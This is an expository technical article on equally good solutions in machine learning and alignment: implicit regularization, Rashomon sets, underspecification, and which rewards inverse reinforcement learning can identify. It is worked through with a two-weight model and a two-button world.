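# Equally good solutions and hidden regularizer choices across alignment methods

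## What does it mean for several solutions to be equally good?

AI alignment is the work of getting AI systems to act as people intend. Much of it involves learning something from data, such as a score for good answers, a model of what a person wants, or a dictionary for reading a network's internal activity. Training searches for the numbers, called weights or parameters, that best fit a set of examples. Often many settings of these numbers fit equally well but give different outputs on inputs the examples don't cover. Which one gets used then depends on something besides the data. This may be a penalty term, a convention about units, a random starting point, or a tendency of the training algorithm, and developers don't always present it as a choice.

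### Two weights and one training case

Most of the problem appears in a model with just two weights, a and b, which takes a pair of numbers (x₁, x₂) and returns a·x₁ + b·x₂. Suppose its only training example has input (2, 1) and target 2. The weights fit this example perfectly whenever 2a + b = 2, which is true for infinitely many pairs (a, b). On a graph of b against a, these pairs form a straight line through (1, 0) and (0, 2).

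An engineer who wants one answer might ask for the smallest weights, but "smallest" can be defined in more than one way. Minimising the sum of squares gives (0.8, 0.4), while minimising the sum of absolute values gives (1, 0), which ignores the second input. On the new input (1, −3), the weights (0.8, 0.4) give 0.8 − 1.2 = −0.4, while (1, 0) gives 1. If a positive number means "approve" and a negative one "refuse", the two models give opposite decisions, even though they fit the training case equally well.

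Rules like these are regularizers, which are terms or constraints added to a training objective to favour some solutions over others that fit equally well. Usually the engineer adds the penalty to the error with an adjustable strength λ, and minimizes ½(2a + b − 2)² + ½λ(a² + b²). The solution is a = 4/(5 + λ), b = 2/(5 + λ). At λ = 1 the solution is (0.67, 0.33), which gives 1.67 on the training case instead of 2, so a penalty that strong worsens the fit as well as breaking the tie. As λ shrinks towards zero, the solution approaches (0.8, 0.4).

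### Regularization that nobody wrote down

Without a penalty, the training algorithm and its starting point still determine which solution is found. Gradient descent, the standard training algorithm, starts from some weights and repeatedly moves them in the direction that lowers the error fastest. For the squared error ½(2a + b − 2)², the gradient is (2a + b − 2) times (2, 1), so every step is a multiple of (2, 1). Weights that start at (0, 0) therefore always have the form (2t, t). They fit the data only when 2(2t) + t = 2, which gives t = 0.4 and weights (0.8, 0.4). With a step size of 0.1, the weights move through (0.4, 0.2), (0.6, 0.3) and (0.7, 0.35), halving the remaining distance at each step.

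That answer has the smallest sum of squares, even though the objective contains no penalty. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) proves the general version for linear equations with more unknowns than equations. If continuous-time gradient descent from zero reaches a perfect fit, it reaches the one with the smallest sum of squares. Solutions found with an explicit penalty approach this same fit as the penalty shrinks to zero. This is an example of implicit regularization, a preference for some solutions that comes from the optimizer, the starting point or the architecture rather than from a term in the objective.

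Small changes to the procedure replace this preference with another. Coordinate descent, which adjusts one weight at a time, lands on (1, 0) if it begins with a and on (0, 2) if it begins with b; *Implicit Regularization in Matrix Factorization* (2017) notes this kind of difference from gradient descent. Zhao also treats the case where the engineer writes each weight as a square, a = u² and b = v², and runs gradient descent on u and v. Each weight then moves at a speed proportional to its current size, so weights near zero barely move. If the weights start tiny and positive, the procedure approaches the solution with the smallest sum of absolute values instead. Changing the units also changes the result. If the second input is recorded in units a tenth the size, the training input becomes (2, 10) and the new one (1, −30), and the solution with the smallest sum of squares is a very different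 model.

| Procedure | Weights (a, b), in the original units | Output on (1, −3) |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest sum of squares | (0.8, 0.4) | −0.4 |
| Smallest sum of absolute values | (1, 0) | 1 |
| Gradient descent from (0, 0) | (0.8, 0.4) | −0.4 |
| Gradient descent from (1, −1) | (1.4, −0.8) | 3.8 |
| Coordinate descent, a first | (1, 0) | 1 |
| Coordinate descent, b first | (0, 2) | −6 |
| Gradient descent on u and v, from a = b = 0.0001 | (0.995, 0.010) | 0.97 |
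| Smallest sum of squares, second input in smaller units | (0.04, 1.92) | −5.73 |

Every row fits the training case. *Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry* (2018) likewise reports that, for a range of algorithms, changing the algorithm or even one of its settings can change the implicit preference. For large networks, researchers usually can't fill in such a table by proof. According to *Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning* (2026), rigorous analysis of implicit regularization is still mostly limited to simple settings. That paper instead tries to measure the effect by finding the explicit penalty that best imitates it.

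Inductive bias is the broadest term, covering everything besides the data that inclines a learner towards one solution, including explicit regularizers. It can be a hard restriction. An engineer who allows only models with b = 0 breaks the tie in favour of (1, 0) before training starts. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (Wilson, 2025) also describes soft inductive biases, which keep every solution available but rank them. Its running example is a high-order polynomial with a penalty that grows with the order of the term. If the data points lie on a straight line, many wiggly curves also pass through all of them, but the straight line has the lowest penalty.

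Researchers disagree about whether a bias towards simple solutions deserves trust. Wilson points to bounds on how far a model's expected error can exceed its training error. The bounds are tighter for models given more weight beforehand, and giving more weight to compressible models yields useful guarantees even for very large networks. In *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor*, Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) are not persuaded by the wider appeal to simplicity. They argue that the classical theorems concern the simplicity of a whole class of models. They know of no theorem linking an individual model's simplicity to good performance on new cases, and what counts as simple depends on the encoding, of which the last row of the table is a small example.

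The two positions seem closer than they sound. Wilson's bound holds for any prior ranking fixed in advance and is tighter when that ranking favors solutions that fit the data, so simplicity matters only through the choice of ranking. The bound also covers only future cases from the same source as the training cases, so it gives no guarantee about inputs like (1, −3) if they never come from that source.

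### What more data would settle

Whether more data would settle the weights of the two-weight model depends on where the data come from. If the second input is always half the first, further cases such as (4, 2) with target 4 only repeat the same equation. If the source also yields an input like (1, 1), with target 1.1, then a = 0.9 and b = 0.2 is the only solution that fits both cases. The engineer can't tell from the single training case which situation applies.

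In econometrics, *The Identification Zoo* (Lewbel, 2018) calls a quantity identified if the model's assumptions and unlimited data of the available type would together determine it uniquely. A solution is identifiable in the same sense. If the inputs are always multiples of (2, 1), we can identify the sum 2a + b but not the separate weights a and b. Solutions that a given kind of data cannot distinguish form an equivalence class, which in this example is the line 2a + b = 2. A normalization, such as setting b to zero, is a convention that picks one member of the class.

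Partial identifiability lies between full knowledge and none: the data narrow the possibilities to a set of candidates. Suppose the engineer knows that neither weight can be negative. Then a lies between 0 and 1, and the output on (1, −3), which equals 7a − 6 for every perfect fit, lies between −6 and 1. Without that assumption, the output could be any number. *Recent Developments in Partial Identification* (Kline and Tamer, 2022) recommends reporting such a set rather than adding assumptions until only one value remains, because assumptions added only to reach one answer may be hard to defend.

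These definitions assume unlimited data, and real data are finite and noisy. Exact ties then matter less than near ties. The standard tool is the Rashomon set, which contains all models whose error is within a stated margin of the best. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) writes it as

R(ε) = { h : L(h) ≤ L(h*) + ε },

where h ranges over the allowed models, L is the error on the data, h* is the best model and ε is the margin. With squared error (2a + b − 2)² and ε = 0.01, the line of perfect fits widens into a strip where 2a + b lies between 1.9 and 2.1. The margin is itself a choice, and for most kinds of model nobody can list the whole set. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, a 2026 paper, therefore separates the full set from the "empirical" one, meaning the good models that particular training runs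 actually reached.

The idea goes back to Breiman (2001), who observed that many different equations can have about the same error. He named this after Kurosawa's film *Rashomon*, in which witnesses to one incident tell very different stories. The term "Rashomon set" came later, from Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2019).

Underspecification is a related state, in which models that score alike on held-out data behave differently on new kinds of input. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) brought the term into wide use with *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, which showed the effect in vision, language and medical systems. In one experiment, they trained 50 copies of a standard image classifier that differed only in the random seed, the number that sets the starting weights and other chance elements of training. Accuracy on the ordinary test was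 nearly constant at 75.9%, with a spread of about 0.11 points. They then ran stress tests, which measure behaviour the ordinary test does not, such as accuracy on pixelated images. *Revisiting Rashomon* (D'Amour, 2021) reports that, across the whole study, stress test results varied much more between copies than ordinary test results did, sometimes by an order of magnitude.

A large Rashomon set does not necessarily imply underspecification, because its members may be near-copies that agree on every input they will receive. Measures of multiplicity quantify how much the members differ.

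### Where the ties come from

Some solutions are equally good because of an exact symmetry. Swapping two hidden units in a neural network, along with their connections, leaves the network's function unchanged, so no amount of data can distinguish the two versions. The difference matters mainly to someone who wants to say what "unit 7" does, since the outputs are identical.

Others arise because the data don't cover the region where the candidates disagree. D'Amour and colleagues give an example from epidemiology, using a simple model in which a transmission rate β and an infectious period of D days determine the course of an epidemic. Infections first grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/D, and little else can be estimated from early counts. A disease with β = 0.3 and D = 10 grows at 0.2 per day, as does one with β = 0.7 and D = 2. But the model predicts that about 30% of the population will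 be infected at the peak of the first epidemic, and about 5% at the peak of the second. When the model was fit only to early counts, its forecast depended on where the search for D began. More early counts would help very little, but data from later in the epidemic, or from patients, would distinguish the two diseases.

*Predicting is not Understanding* (Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad, 2022) describes the same gap in image recognition. If the training photographs show birds only in nature and cars only in cities, a model can classify them correctly by recognizing either the object or the background. Its accuracy on more photographs of that kind cannot show which one it uses, or whether it will recognize a bird in a street.

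Limited, noisy data produce near ties even where coverage is good. Breiman's example is choosing the best five predictors out of 30. There are about 140,000 possible subsets, and typically many have errors within 1% of the lowest. His three sample equations share almost no variables, so different variables appear to matter in each. *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025) attributes the effect to noise in the world, and adds that problems without noise may not show it to the same extent. That seems right for near ties in prediction error, but it doesn't hold for exact ties, since the two-weight example contains no noise.

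In practice, limited data and poor coverage often occur together. Genetic risk scores rely on variants that people tend to inherit in clusters, so analysts pick one variant to represent each cluster. D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 risk scores for eye pressure, each with a different choice of representatives. The scores performed about equally well on British participants, but their performance there was only weakly correlated with their performance on participants the study classed as non-British (a rank correlation of 0.135).

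The search for a solution can also produce several, because training error may have many local optima (settings that no small change improves) and the starting point determines which one the algorithm finds. Breiman trained a small network 100 times from random starting weights on simple three-dimensional data and found 32 distinct minima, with about equal test error but each giving a different picture of the data. The contents of the sparse dictionaries that researchers use to interpret language models also depend partly on the random seed.

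### One optimum, wrong question

A similar but separate problem arises when the objective has exactly one optimum, but the choice of objective went unexamined. Suppose three people rate the same item 0, 0 and 3. The single number that minimizes squared error is their mean, 1, while the one that minimizes absolute error is their median, 0. Neither calculation involves a tie, and adding more raters will not reconcile the results if opinions really are that lopsided. The two objectives differ in how much weight they give one strong opinion, and an engineer who uses squared error out of habit has chosen that weight without considering it. In *Systemizing Multiplicity*, Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi (2025) call such decisions conventional, to distinguish them from intentional choices, whose effects the developer understands, and from arbitrary ones such as the seed.

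Retraining with new seeds can expose underspecification but not a bad objective. D'Amour and colleagues contrast their findings with a skin-cancer classifier that relied on the ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. The marks predicted the diagnosis in the training data, so the most accurate model had to use them. Every retrained copy would probably share this defect, so agreement between copies is weak evidence that the model is right.

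### When a tie does no harm

Many ties don't need to be broken, because the tied solutions give the same outputs wherever they will be used. In the two-weight example, every perfect fit returns 2k on the input (2k, k), for any k. If the model will only receive inputs of that form, the engineer can pick any point on the line. On any other input, different points on the line give different outputs.

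*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) states the condition in general form. Let f(R) be the data that a candidate R would produce, given unlimited observation, and g(R) the result someone wants to compute from R. The ambiguity is harmless if any two candidates that produce the same data also lead to the same result, meaning that f(R₁) = f(R₂) always implies g(R₁) = g(R₂). Whether a tie is harmless therefore depends on both the data and the use, so a harmless tie can stop being harmless when someone uses the same solution for a new purpose.

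The candidate solutions here are reward functions. A reward function assigns a number to a step or an outcome according to how good it is. A policy gives the probability of each possible action in each situation; a language model is a policy whose actions are pieces of text. Different reward functions can lead to the same best policy. Doubling every reward doesn't change which policy is best, and neither does potential shaping, which adds a bonus for reaching a situation and subtracts it on leaving. Someone who only wants the best policy in the same environment can ignore both differences.

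For language models, developers often learn the reward from human comparisons. People see two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one, and developers train a network, the reward model, to give each response a score that accounts for the picks. The link between scores and picks is usually the Bradley-Terry model. If responses A and B have scores r(A) and r(B), it assumes that

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))).

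The predicted preference between two responses depends only on the difference between their scores. Scores of 3 for A and 2 for B imply that people choose A about 73% of the time, and so do scores of 103 and 102. Since people compare responses only within a prompt, adding a different constant to each prompt's scores doesn't change the fit, so the resulting solutions are exactly tied. The constants don't affect which response to a prompt scores highest, but they can mislead anyone who reads a score of 5 on one prompt as better than a score of 4 on another.

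Skalse and colleagues show that noisy comparisons that follow this formula carry more information than noiseless ones. If people always picked the higher-scoring response, their picks would reveal only the order of the scores. With noisy picks, the model turns a 73% majority into a gap of about 1, so unlimited comparisons also determine the sizes of the gaps. But if people's errors don't follow the assumed formula, the model is misspecified, and the gaps it infers may not match what people value, even with unlimited data.

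## Which rewards explain the same behaviour, and how is one chosen?

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from behaviour. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward and looks for a policy that earns a lot of it. The inverse problem starts with demonstrations, such as recordings of a skilled driver, and looks for a reward that would make someone drive like that. An engineer could train a network to copy the driver's actions without inferring a reward, but the reward may help predict what the driver would do when circumstances change, such as in another car or on another road. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) gives this as the reason for wanting the demonstrator's own reward rather than any reward that reproduces the observed actions.

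To infer rewards from actions, the engineer needs a model of how the demonstrator plans, and three are standard. An optimal demonstrator always picks an action with the highest long-run reward. A Boltzmann-rational demonstrator picks better actions more often, and errs more when errors reduce that reward only slightly. A maximum causal entropy demonstrator gets a bonus for unpredictable behaviour on top of the reward, so it also spreads its choices over several actions. Even if the engineer knows which model is right and how noisy the demonstrator is, many rewards fit the demonstrations. Without that knowledge, the demonstrations narrow down the reward far less.

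### Potential shaping

At each step an agent is in a state s, takes an action a and lands in a next state s′. Later rewards count for less, by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, so a run with rewards r₀, r₁, r₂, … has the return r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … . Now give every state an arbitrary number Φ(s), its potential, and change the reward to

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, studied this change, called potential shaping, as a way to give a learning agent hints without altering which policy is best. To see why it works, add up the new terms along a run through states s₀, s₁, s₂, …:

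(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + γ²(γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)) + …

The γΦ(s₁) in the first bracket cancels the −γΦ(s₁) from the second, and the later terms cancel in the same way. After n steps only γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀) remains, and γⁿΦ(sₙ) shrinks to zero as the run gets longer. Every run that starts in s₀ therefore loses the same amount, Φ(s₀), whatever the agent does, so a plan that was best before the change is still best after it.

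Noisy demonstrators also behave the same under both rewards. Let Q(s, a) be the expected return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally from then on. Shaping lowers Q(s, a) by Φ(s) for every action, so the differences between actions in the same state don't change. A Boltzmann-rational demonstrator's choice probabilities depend only on those differences, so they don't change either. Skalse and colleagues prove the matching result for maximum causal entropy demonstrators. No number of demonstrations in that environment can distinguish R from R′.

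*Policy invariance under reward transformations* also shows that, without assumptions about the environment, shaping and multiplying all rewards by a positive constant are the only changes sure to preserve the best policies. In a particular environment, other changes may also preserve them.

### Two states and two buttons

Suppose a world has two states, A and B, and two buttons. "Stay" keeps the current state, "move" switches to the other, and γ = 0.5. The reward R1 is 1 for every step that begins in B and 0 for every step that begins in A. Setting Φ(A) = 0 and Φ(B) = 2 turns R1 into a second reward, R2.

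| State and button | Lands in | R1 | R2 = R1 + 0.5Φ(next state) − Φ(state) | Q under R1 | Q under R2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, stay | A | 0 | 0 + 0 − 0 = 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| A, move | B | 0 | 0 + 1 − 0 = 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B, stay | B | 1 | 1 + 1 − 2 = 0 | 2 | 0 |
| B, move | A | 1 | 1 + 0 − 2 = −1 | 1.5 | −0.5 |

With either reward, the best plan is to move to B and stay there. The better button also beats the worse one by 0.5 in each state under both rewards, so even noisy demonstrators would press each button as often under R1 as under R2. But the rewards describe different preferences. Someone with R1 values being in B, while someone with R2 gains 1 for moving to B, loses 1 for leaving, and gains nothing from being there.

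Now suppose the buttons in A swap effects, so that "stay" leads to B and "move" leaves the agent in A. The buttons in B work as before. An agent that maximizes R1 presses "stay" in A to reach B. An agent that maximizes R2 keeps pressing "move", which gives a reward of 1 each time and a return of 1/(1 − 0.5) = 2. Pressing "stay" would give it 0 and lead to B, from which no plan has a return above 0. The R2 agent therefore remains in A for ever and gets no reward under R1.

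This is consistent with the proof that shaping is always safe. In the formula, the bonus depends on where the agent lands, while the R2 column of the table lists rewards by button. Before the rewiring, the button determined the landing state, so the list lost no information. After it, the formula would assign the bonus for reaching B to "stay", and the agent would still go to B, but the R2 column still has the old numbers. Skalse and colleagues note that in a deterministic environment, a reward that depends only on state and action can absorb any potential shaping in this way.

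A learned reward that takes the landing state as an input doesn't solve the problem by itself, because pressing "stay" in A never led to B before the rewiring. The demonstrations therefore contain no evidence about the reward for that transition, and the learner can assign it any value.

### What each kind of data leaves open

Demonstrations are only one source of evidence about rewards. For several such sources, Skalse and colleagues worked out which changes to the reward the data could never reveal. They assumed unlimited data, a finite set of states and actions, and an engineer who correctly models how the data was produced. A "fragment" below is any stretch of behaviour, including a single step.

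| Unlimited data of this kind | Changes to the reward that go undetected | Enough to find a best policy in the same environment? |
|---|---|---|
| A policy that uses all the optimal actions and no others | Any change that keeps the same optimal actions in every state | Yes |
| A Boltzmann-rational or maximum causal entropy policy | Potential shaping; shifting reward between an action's possible next states while the average stays fixed | Yes |
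| Noisy comparisons of fragments | Changes to transitions that cannot happen | Yes |
| Noisy comparisons of whole runs from the starting states | Potential shaping with equal potential at all starting states; changes to transitions that no run can reach | Yes |
| Noiseless comparisons of fragments | At least rescaling and changes to impossible transitions; in some environments, any change that keeps the order of the rewards and leaves zeros at zero | Not always |

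Optimal behaviour is consistent with the widest range of rewards. In the original two-button world, a reward of 100 for each step in B fits it as well as a reward of 1, and so does an extra penalty of 50 for pressing the wrong button. If the demonstrator is noisy and the engineer knows the noise level, the engineer can rule out those alternatives, because the amount of reward a mistake loses affects how often the demonstrator makes it.

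Noisy comparisons can do better still. The noise formula is the Bradley-Terry model with returns in place of scores, multiplied by a number β for how consistently people choose. Suppose people compare a single step with an empty fragment, which contains no steps and has return 0. If P is the share who prefer the step, then the reward of that step is

R(s, a, s′) = (1/β) log(P / (1 − P)).

With β = 1, about 73% of people would choose a step of staying in B over nothing if R1 were right, and 50% would if R2 were right. Asking people to make this choice can therefore distinguish R1 from R2, which no demonstration in the original world could do. But it is an odd question to ask a person, and the answers give the size of the reward only if β is known.

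Whether comparisons can distinguish R1 from R2 also depends on which runs people compare. If all runs start in A, shaping with Φ(A) = 0 changes no return, so R1 and R2 predict the same answer to every question. If some start in B, the two rewards can rank runs differently. For example, staying in B from the start has return 2 under R1 and 0 under R2, while starting in A and moving to B has return 1 under both.

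The last row of the table is the exception because noiseless comparisons reveal only the order of the returns, and the gaps between returns matter when outcomes depend on chance. If people always prefer run X to run Y and run Y to run Z, returns of 3, 1 and 0 fit that order, and so do returns of 1.2, 1 and 0. If an agent must then choose between Y for certain and a coin flip between X and Z, the flip is worth 1.5 under the first set of returns, so the agent should take it, but only 0.6 under the second, so the agent should take Y. Noisy choices would show which set is right, and asking people to choose between gambles would also help. According to Skalse and colleagues, choices between gambles over whole runs determine the reward except for its scale, shaping with equal potential at all starting states, and the rewards of unreachable transitions.

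The remaining ambiguity in the other rows is harmless to an engineer who wants a best policy in the environment where the data came from. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) extends this to comparisons between any two policies when the data come from a maximum causal entropy demonstrator. Shaping subtracts the same Φ(s) from the value of both policies in state s, so the difference between their values is the same for every reward in the equivalence class. Someone deciding which of two driving policies the demonstrator would prefer on the same roads therefore doesn't need to choose among those rewards.

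### When the dynamics change

In the two-button world, one button changed to do the opposite of what it did before, but Skalse and colleagues prove that much smaller changes can cause the same trouble. Their transfer theorem concerns rewards that depend on the next state. For any training and deployment environments, and any choice of expected rewards for the states and actions where their transition probabilities differ, some reward gives exactly those expected rewards in deployment and still fits the training data as well as the true reward does. The theorem covers every kind of data computable from Q, including data from all three kinds of demonstrator.

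The proof uses the second row of the table, the shifting of reward between possible next states. Suppose an action leads to X or Y with equal chance in training and has an expected reward of 1. Behaviour determines at most this average, so the rewards x and y for landing in X and Y can be any pair with x + y = 2. If the action leads to X 60% of the time in deployment, its expected reward becomes 0.6x + 0.4y = 0.8 + 0.2x. Since x can be any number, so can this expected reward. For example, it is −10 when x = −54 and y = 56.

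Those are extreme rewards for a small change in probabilities, which limits how much the theorem should worry an engineer. If all rewards must lie between −3 and 3, then x lies between −1 and 3, and the expected reward in deployment lies between 0.6 and 1.4. Capping the size of rewards therefore bounds the prediction. The theorem describes all compatible rewards but doesn't predict which one a given algorithm will return.

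This ambiguity also requires a reward that can depend on the next state. If the reward depends only on the state and the action, there is nothing to shift between next states, and this source of ambiguity disappears. Potential shaping remains, however, and in the two-button world it was enough to keep the agent in A. Restricting the reward in this way also assumes something about what the demonstrator cares about. People often care more about outcomes than about the actions that led to them, and a reward that doesn't depend on the outcome will misrepresent their preferences once the link between actions and outcomes changes.

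### Rules for picking one reward

Most methods return a single reward, even when several explain the same behaviour. They use different rules to choose it, and in a new environment the rule can matter as much as the data.

**Maximum margin.** Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) characterizes all the rewards for which a given policy is optimal. These always include a constant reward, which doesn't explain the demonstrator's choices because it makes every action optimal. To avoid it, Ng and Russell look for the reward under which the demonstrator's actions beat the alternatives by the widest margin. In the two-button world, with a reward that depends only on the state, the demonstrator's policy is optimal whenever the reward in B is at least as high as the reward in A. The margin, summed over the two states, equals the reward in B minus the reward in A. Scaling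 up the rewards can increase this margin without limit, so the engineer has to cap them. If rewards must lie between −1 and 1, the rule picks −1 for A and 1 for B.

This rule favours rewards that make the demonstrator's choices look as decisive as possible. It can also fail to pick a single reward. If the reward may depend on the button as well, the margin in this example is largest when (B, stay) has reward 1 and both wrong buttons have reward −1. The reward for (A, move) cancels out of the sum, so any value between −1 and 1 gives the same margin. After the rewiring, an agent goes to B if that value is negative and stays in A if it is positive, so its behaviour depends on which value the optimization software happens to return.

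In the maximum entropy approach, the demonstrator maximizes the reward plus λ times the entropy of its choices, a measure of how evenly it spreads them over the available actions. This bonus gives each reward exactly one best policy, whereas without it a demonstrator with two equally good actions could mix them in any proportion. Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues (2025) note in *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* that a given policy is still consistent with more than one reward.

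Cao and colleagues give the exact set. Choose any function v that assigns a number to each state. Then there is exactly one reward, depending on state and action, for which the demonstrator's policy π is optimal and v is the value function (the expected return, entropy bonus included, from each state):

R(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ E[v(s′)],

where E averages over the next states that action a can lead to. A count of the unknowns gives the same answer. With n states and k actions, the reward consists of nk numbers. The policy supplies only n(k − 1) independent ones, because the probabilities in each state sum to 1. That leaves n numbers free, one per state. In the two-button world there are two, the potentials of A and B.

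The simplest member of this set has v = 0 everywhere, so the reward of an action is λ times the logarithm of how often the demonstrator takes it. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* points out that this reward always fits perfectly. It only restates the demonstrator's habits. For a nearly noiseless demonstrator in the two-button world, the reward is about −0.5 for each wrong button and 0 for each right one. An agent trained on it keeps pressing "move" in A after the rewiring.

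In practice, engineers narrow the set by restricting the candidate rewards, often to weighted sums of a few chosen features. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) shows that, with unlimited data, the usual maximum entropy method then amounts to maximum likelihood, so it finds the reward in the class whose policy makes the demonstrations most probable. The result therefore depends on which rewards the features can express. If the only feature is "the agent is in B", the method finds R1. If there is a feature for every combination of state and button, R1 and R2 tie again, and engineers need another criterion to choose between them.

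A Bayesian learner starts with a probability for each reward, called the prior, and updates it on the demonstrations. Two rewards that predict the same behaviour receive the same update, so only the prior determines which of them is more probable. If R1 starts out twice as probable as R2, it is still twice as probable after a million demonstrations.

Ramachandran and Amir, who introduced the Bayesian method in 2007, proposed a prior that is uniform over all rewards between −1 and 1. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, show that this prior favours some policies over others before any data arrive. This can be checked by hand in the two-button world. If the four rewards are drawn independently from the prior, pressing "stay" in both states is the best policy in 5/36 of cases, or about 14%, while each of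 the other three policies is best in 31/108, or about 29%. Staying in both states is best less often because it requires that neither state be much better than the other.

Lazzati and Metelli build priors that remove this bias, and take the centroid, or average, of the compatible rewards within a bounded region. A policy's expected return is linear in the reward, so the policy with the best average return over many rewards is also the best policy for their average, and planning needs only that one reward. They contrast this with methods that accept any compatible reward, which may not be the right one, and with methods that guard against the worst compatible reward, which can be hard to compute. Their approach still builds in a preference, as any prior must. It is indifferent between policies instead of between rewards, and the region it averages over depends on the environment in which the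 demonstrator acted. This dependence seems odd in a belief about what a person wants, since the person presumably wanted it before entering that environment.

Economists know this problem as dynamic discrete choice. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) proves that the standard economic model, in which people act on the reward plus a certain kind of random shock, makes the same predictions as the maximum entropy model. To choose among rewards, economists usually fix the reward of one action, the anchor, in every state, typically at zero. In Rust's study of bus maintenance, the anchor is replacing the engine.

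The anchor determines the remaining rewards in three steps. First, the ratio of two actions' probabilities in a state gives the difference between their Q values. Second, because the reward at the anchor is known, the only unknowns in the planning equation there are the values of states, and the equation has one solution. Third, subtracting the discounted value of the next state from each Q value gives the reward.

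Kang calls the anchor "a normalization, not a restriction" because it doesn't limit which behaviour the model can represent. That is right for the environment where the demonstrations took place. But once an engineer uses the result in changed conditions, the anchor becomes a factual claim that doing nothing is worth the same in every state. In the two-button world, the natural anchor is "stay", the button for doing nothing, and R2 is the only compatible reward that assigns zero to "stay" in both states. If the demonstrator's real reward is R1, that claim is false, and following the standard convention leads to a reward that keeps the agent in A after the rewiring.

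*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* generalizes the anchor to any rule that fixes a weighted average of the rewards in each state. For instance, the engineer can require the rewards to sum to zero, or can take the average from other data, which in a medical setting could be records of how patients fared under standard care. The second option adds evidence that can narrow the choice. If separate records show that the average payoff is 0 in A and 1 in B, the only compatible reward is R1.

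**The smallest reward.** Belomestny and colleagues choose the compatible reward with the smallest average square, weighting each state and action by how often the demonstrator visits it. This favours rewards close to zero in familiar situations but allows large ones in rare situations. The minimum is unique, and errors in the estimated policy grow only modestly when the method converts the policy into a reward. Belomestny and colleagues also prove how quickly the estimate approaches this smallest reward as demonstrations accumulate. They acknowledge that the target is a convention by calling it a canonical representative, so fast convergence doesn't show that the demonstrator had this reward in mind. With equal weights, the smallest reward in the two-button world is −0.3, 0.1, 0.3 and −0.1, in the order of the earlier table.

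Another approach is to let the reward depend only on the state, not the action. This works well in the two-button world. A shaping term keeps the reward state-only only if it is the same for both buttons in A. Since one button leads to A and the other to B, Φ(A) must equal Φ(B), so the reward can vary only by a constant. Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, which trains a classifier to tell the demonstrator's behaviour from the learner's, relies on this restriction. According to Kang, its guarantee requires a true reward that depends only on the state, deterministic transitions, enough overlap in where actions lead, and training that reaches an exact equilibrium. If any of these conditions fails, the ambiguity can return.

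The next table applies these rules to the two-button world. Every row makes "move to B and stay" the best plan before the rewiring.

| Rule | A, stay | A, move | B, stay | B, move | Best plan from A after the rewiring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State-only reward (R1, up to a constant) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | Go to B |
| Maximum margin, state-only, capped at 1 | −1 | −1 | 1 | 1 | Go to B |
| Anchor: "stay" pays zero (R2) | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 | Remain in A |
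| Anchor: "move" pays zero | −1/3 | 0 | 1/3 | 0 | Tie |
| Rewards in each state sum to zero | −0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | −0.25 | Remain in A |
| Smallest sum of squares | −0.3 | 0.1 | 0.3 | −0.1 | Remain in A |
| Value function zero, very little noise | −0.5 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | Remain in A |

The rows that lead to B do so because they assume that reward depends only on the state, which happens to be true of R1. If the demonstrator actually enjoyed pressing "move" in A, those rows would give the wrong answer and the R2 row would give the right one.

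### Watching the demonstrator somewhere else

More demonstrations in the same environment would not resolve this ambiguity, but demonstrations in a different one might. Cao and colleagues prove that two sets of demonstrations can be enough to determine the reward up to an added constant. The demonstrators must follow the maximum entropy model and have the same reward, but act in sufficiently different environments or discount the future at different rates.

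A single policy does not separate the immediate reward of an action from the value of where it leads. For each environment, the formula for R(s, a) gives a set of candidate rewards, one for every choice of the value function v. With two environments, the true reward must belong to both sets. Setting the two expressions equal gives one linear equation for each state and action, with two unknown values per state. If these equations leave only a constant undetermined, Cao and colleagues call the pair value-distinguishing.

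The two-button world before and after the rewiring is such a pair. It gives four equations in four unknowns, and these require the undetermined part of the value function to be equal in A and B. Watching the demonstrator press buttons in the rewired world would therefore rule out R2 and every other row of the table that isn't R1 plus a constant. The constant doesn't affect the agent's behaviour in a task that never ends, but in one that can end, it would increase or decrease the agent's incentive to finish.

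A second environment does not always help. If the buttons have no effect on where the agent goes next, the demonstrator never has to trade a reward now against a better position later, so the equations cannot separate the immediate reward from the value of the later position. An optimal demonstrator also reveals less than a noisy one. Its behaviour in the rewired world would rule out R2, but not a version of R1 with every reward doubled, which would lead to the same behaviour in both worlds.

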